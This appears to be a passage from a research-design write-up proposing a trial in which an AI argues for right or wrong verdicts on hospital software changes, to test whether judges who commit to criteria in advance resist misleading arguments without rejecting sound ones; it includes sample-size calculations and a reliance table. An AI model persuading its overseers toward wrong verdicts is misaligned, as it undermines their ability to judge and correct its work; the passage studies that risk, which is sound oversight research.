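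In the missing trial, each participant would judge one software change from a varied collection. Researchers would use past changes with known results, so that each has a right verdict. They would choose changes that do well on some criteria and badly on others, so that the weights affect the verdict. Half the participants would first fix their criteria, weights and decision rule. The others would spend the same time writing about what the hospital needs without settling on any of these, to control for the effect of extra thought.

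An AI would then argue for either the right verdict or the wrong one, and could propose different weights. Rahman and colleagues similarly balanced true and false claims. Half of the arguments for right verdicts should favour approval and half rejection, and the same should hold for wrong verdicts. Otherwise, if committing to criteria first only made people more suspicious and more likely to reject, that effect could look like better judgement.

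The researchers would count every wrong verdict, including those reached by correctly applying badly chosen weights, because committing to a rubric can cause such errors. For judges who committed, they would also record the verdict that the decision rule implied. This would show whether any benefit came from following the rule or from scoring the change more carefully.

Suppose a misleading argument leads 40% of uncommitted judges to the wrong verdict, and researchers want to be able to detect a fall to 30%. They use the standard 5% significance level and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size if it is real. The number of judges needed in each group is

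*n* = [1.96√(2 × 0.35 × 0.65) + 0.84√(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7)]² / 0.1² ≈ 356.

This gives 712 people who hear misleading arguments, and another 712 would hear sound ones, for a total of 1,424. If researchers tried to save money by recruiting only 356 people with commitment and 356 without, and split each group between the two kinds of argument, the chance of detecting the fall among those who heard misleading arguments would drop to about 50%.

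The test needs AI arguments for both correct and incorrect conclusions, because committing to a rubric in advance could reduce wrongful persuasion simply by reducing all persuasion. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) explains that researchers call accepting wrong AI advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) likewise counts "corrective" overrides of wrong advice separately from "detrimental" overrides of correct advice.

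| How committing affects judges | Wrong after a misleading argument | Wrong after a sound argument | Wrong overall if 80% of arguments are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 40% | 20% | 24% |
| They distinguish good arguments from bad | 30% | 20% | 22% |
| They resist every argument | 30% | 30% | 30% |

A trial with only misleading arguments would show the same success in the last two rows. But in the last row, commitment makes the hospital's decisions worse overall, because most of the arguments its overseers resist are sound.

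Even the full trial might not settle whether a hospital should adopt the practice. With 356 judges per group, the difference in error rates after sound arguments would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. If 80% of arguments are sound, a 2.5-point increase in errors after sound arguments would cancel out the 10-point gain on misleading ones. Reducing the margin to 2.5 points would take about 2,000 judges in each of the two groups that hear sound arguments. The trial would need fewer people if each judged several changes, but the reduction would be less than proportional because one person's verdicts tend to be similar.
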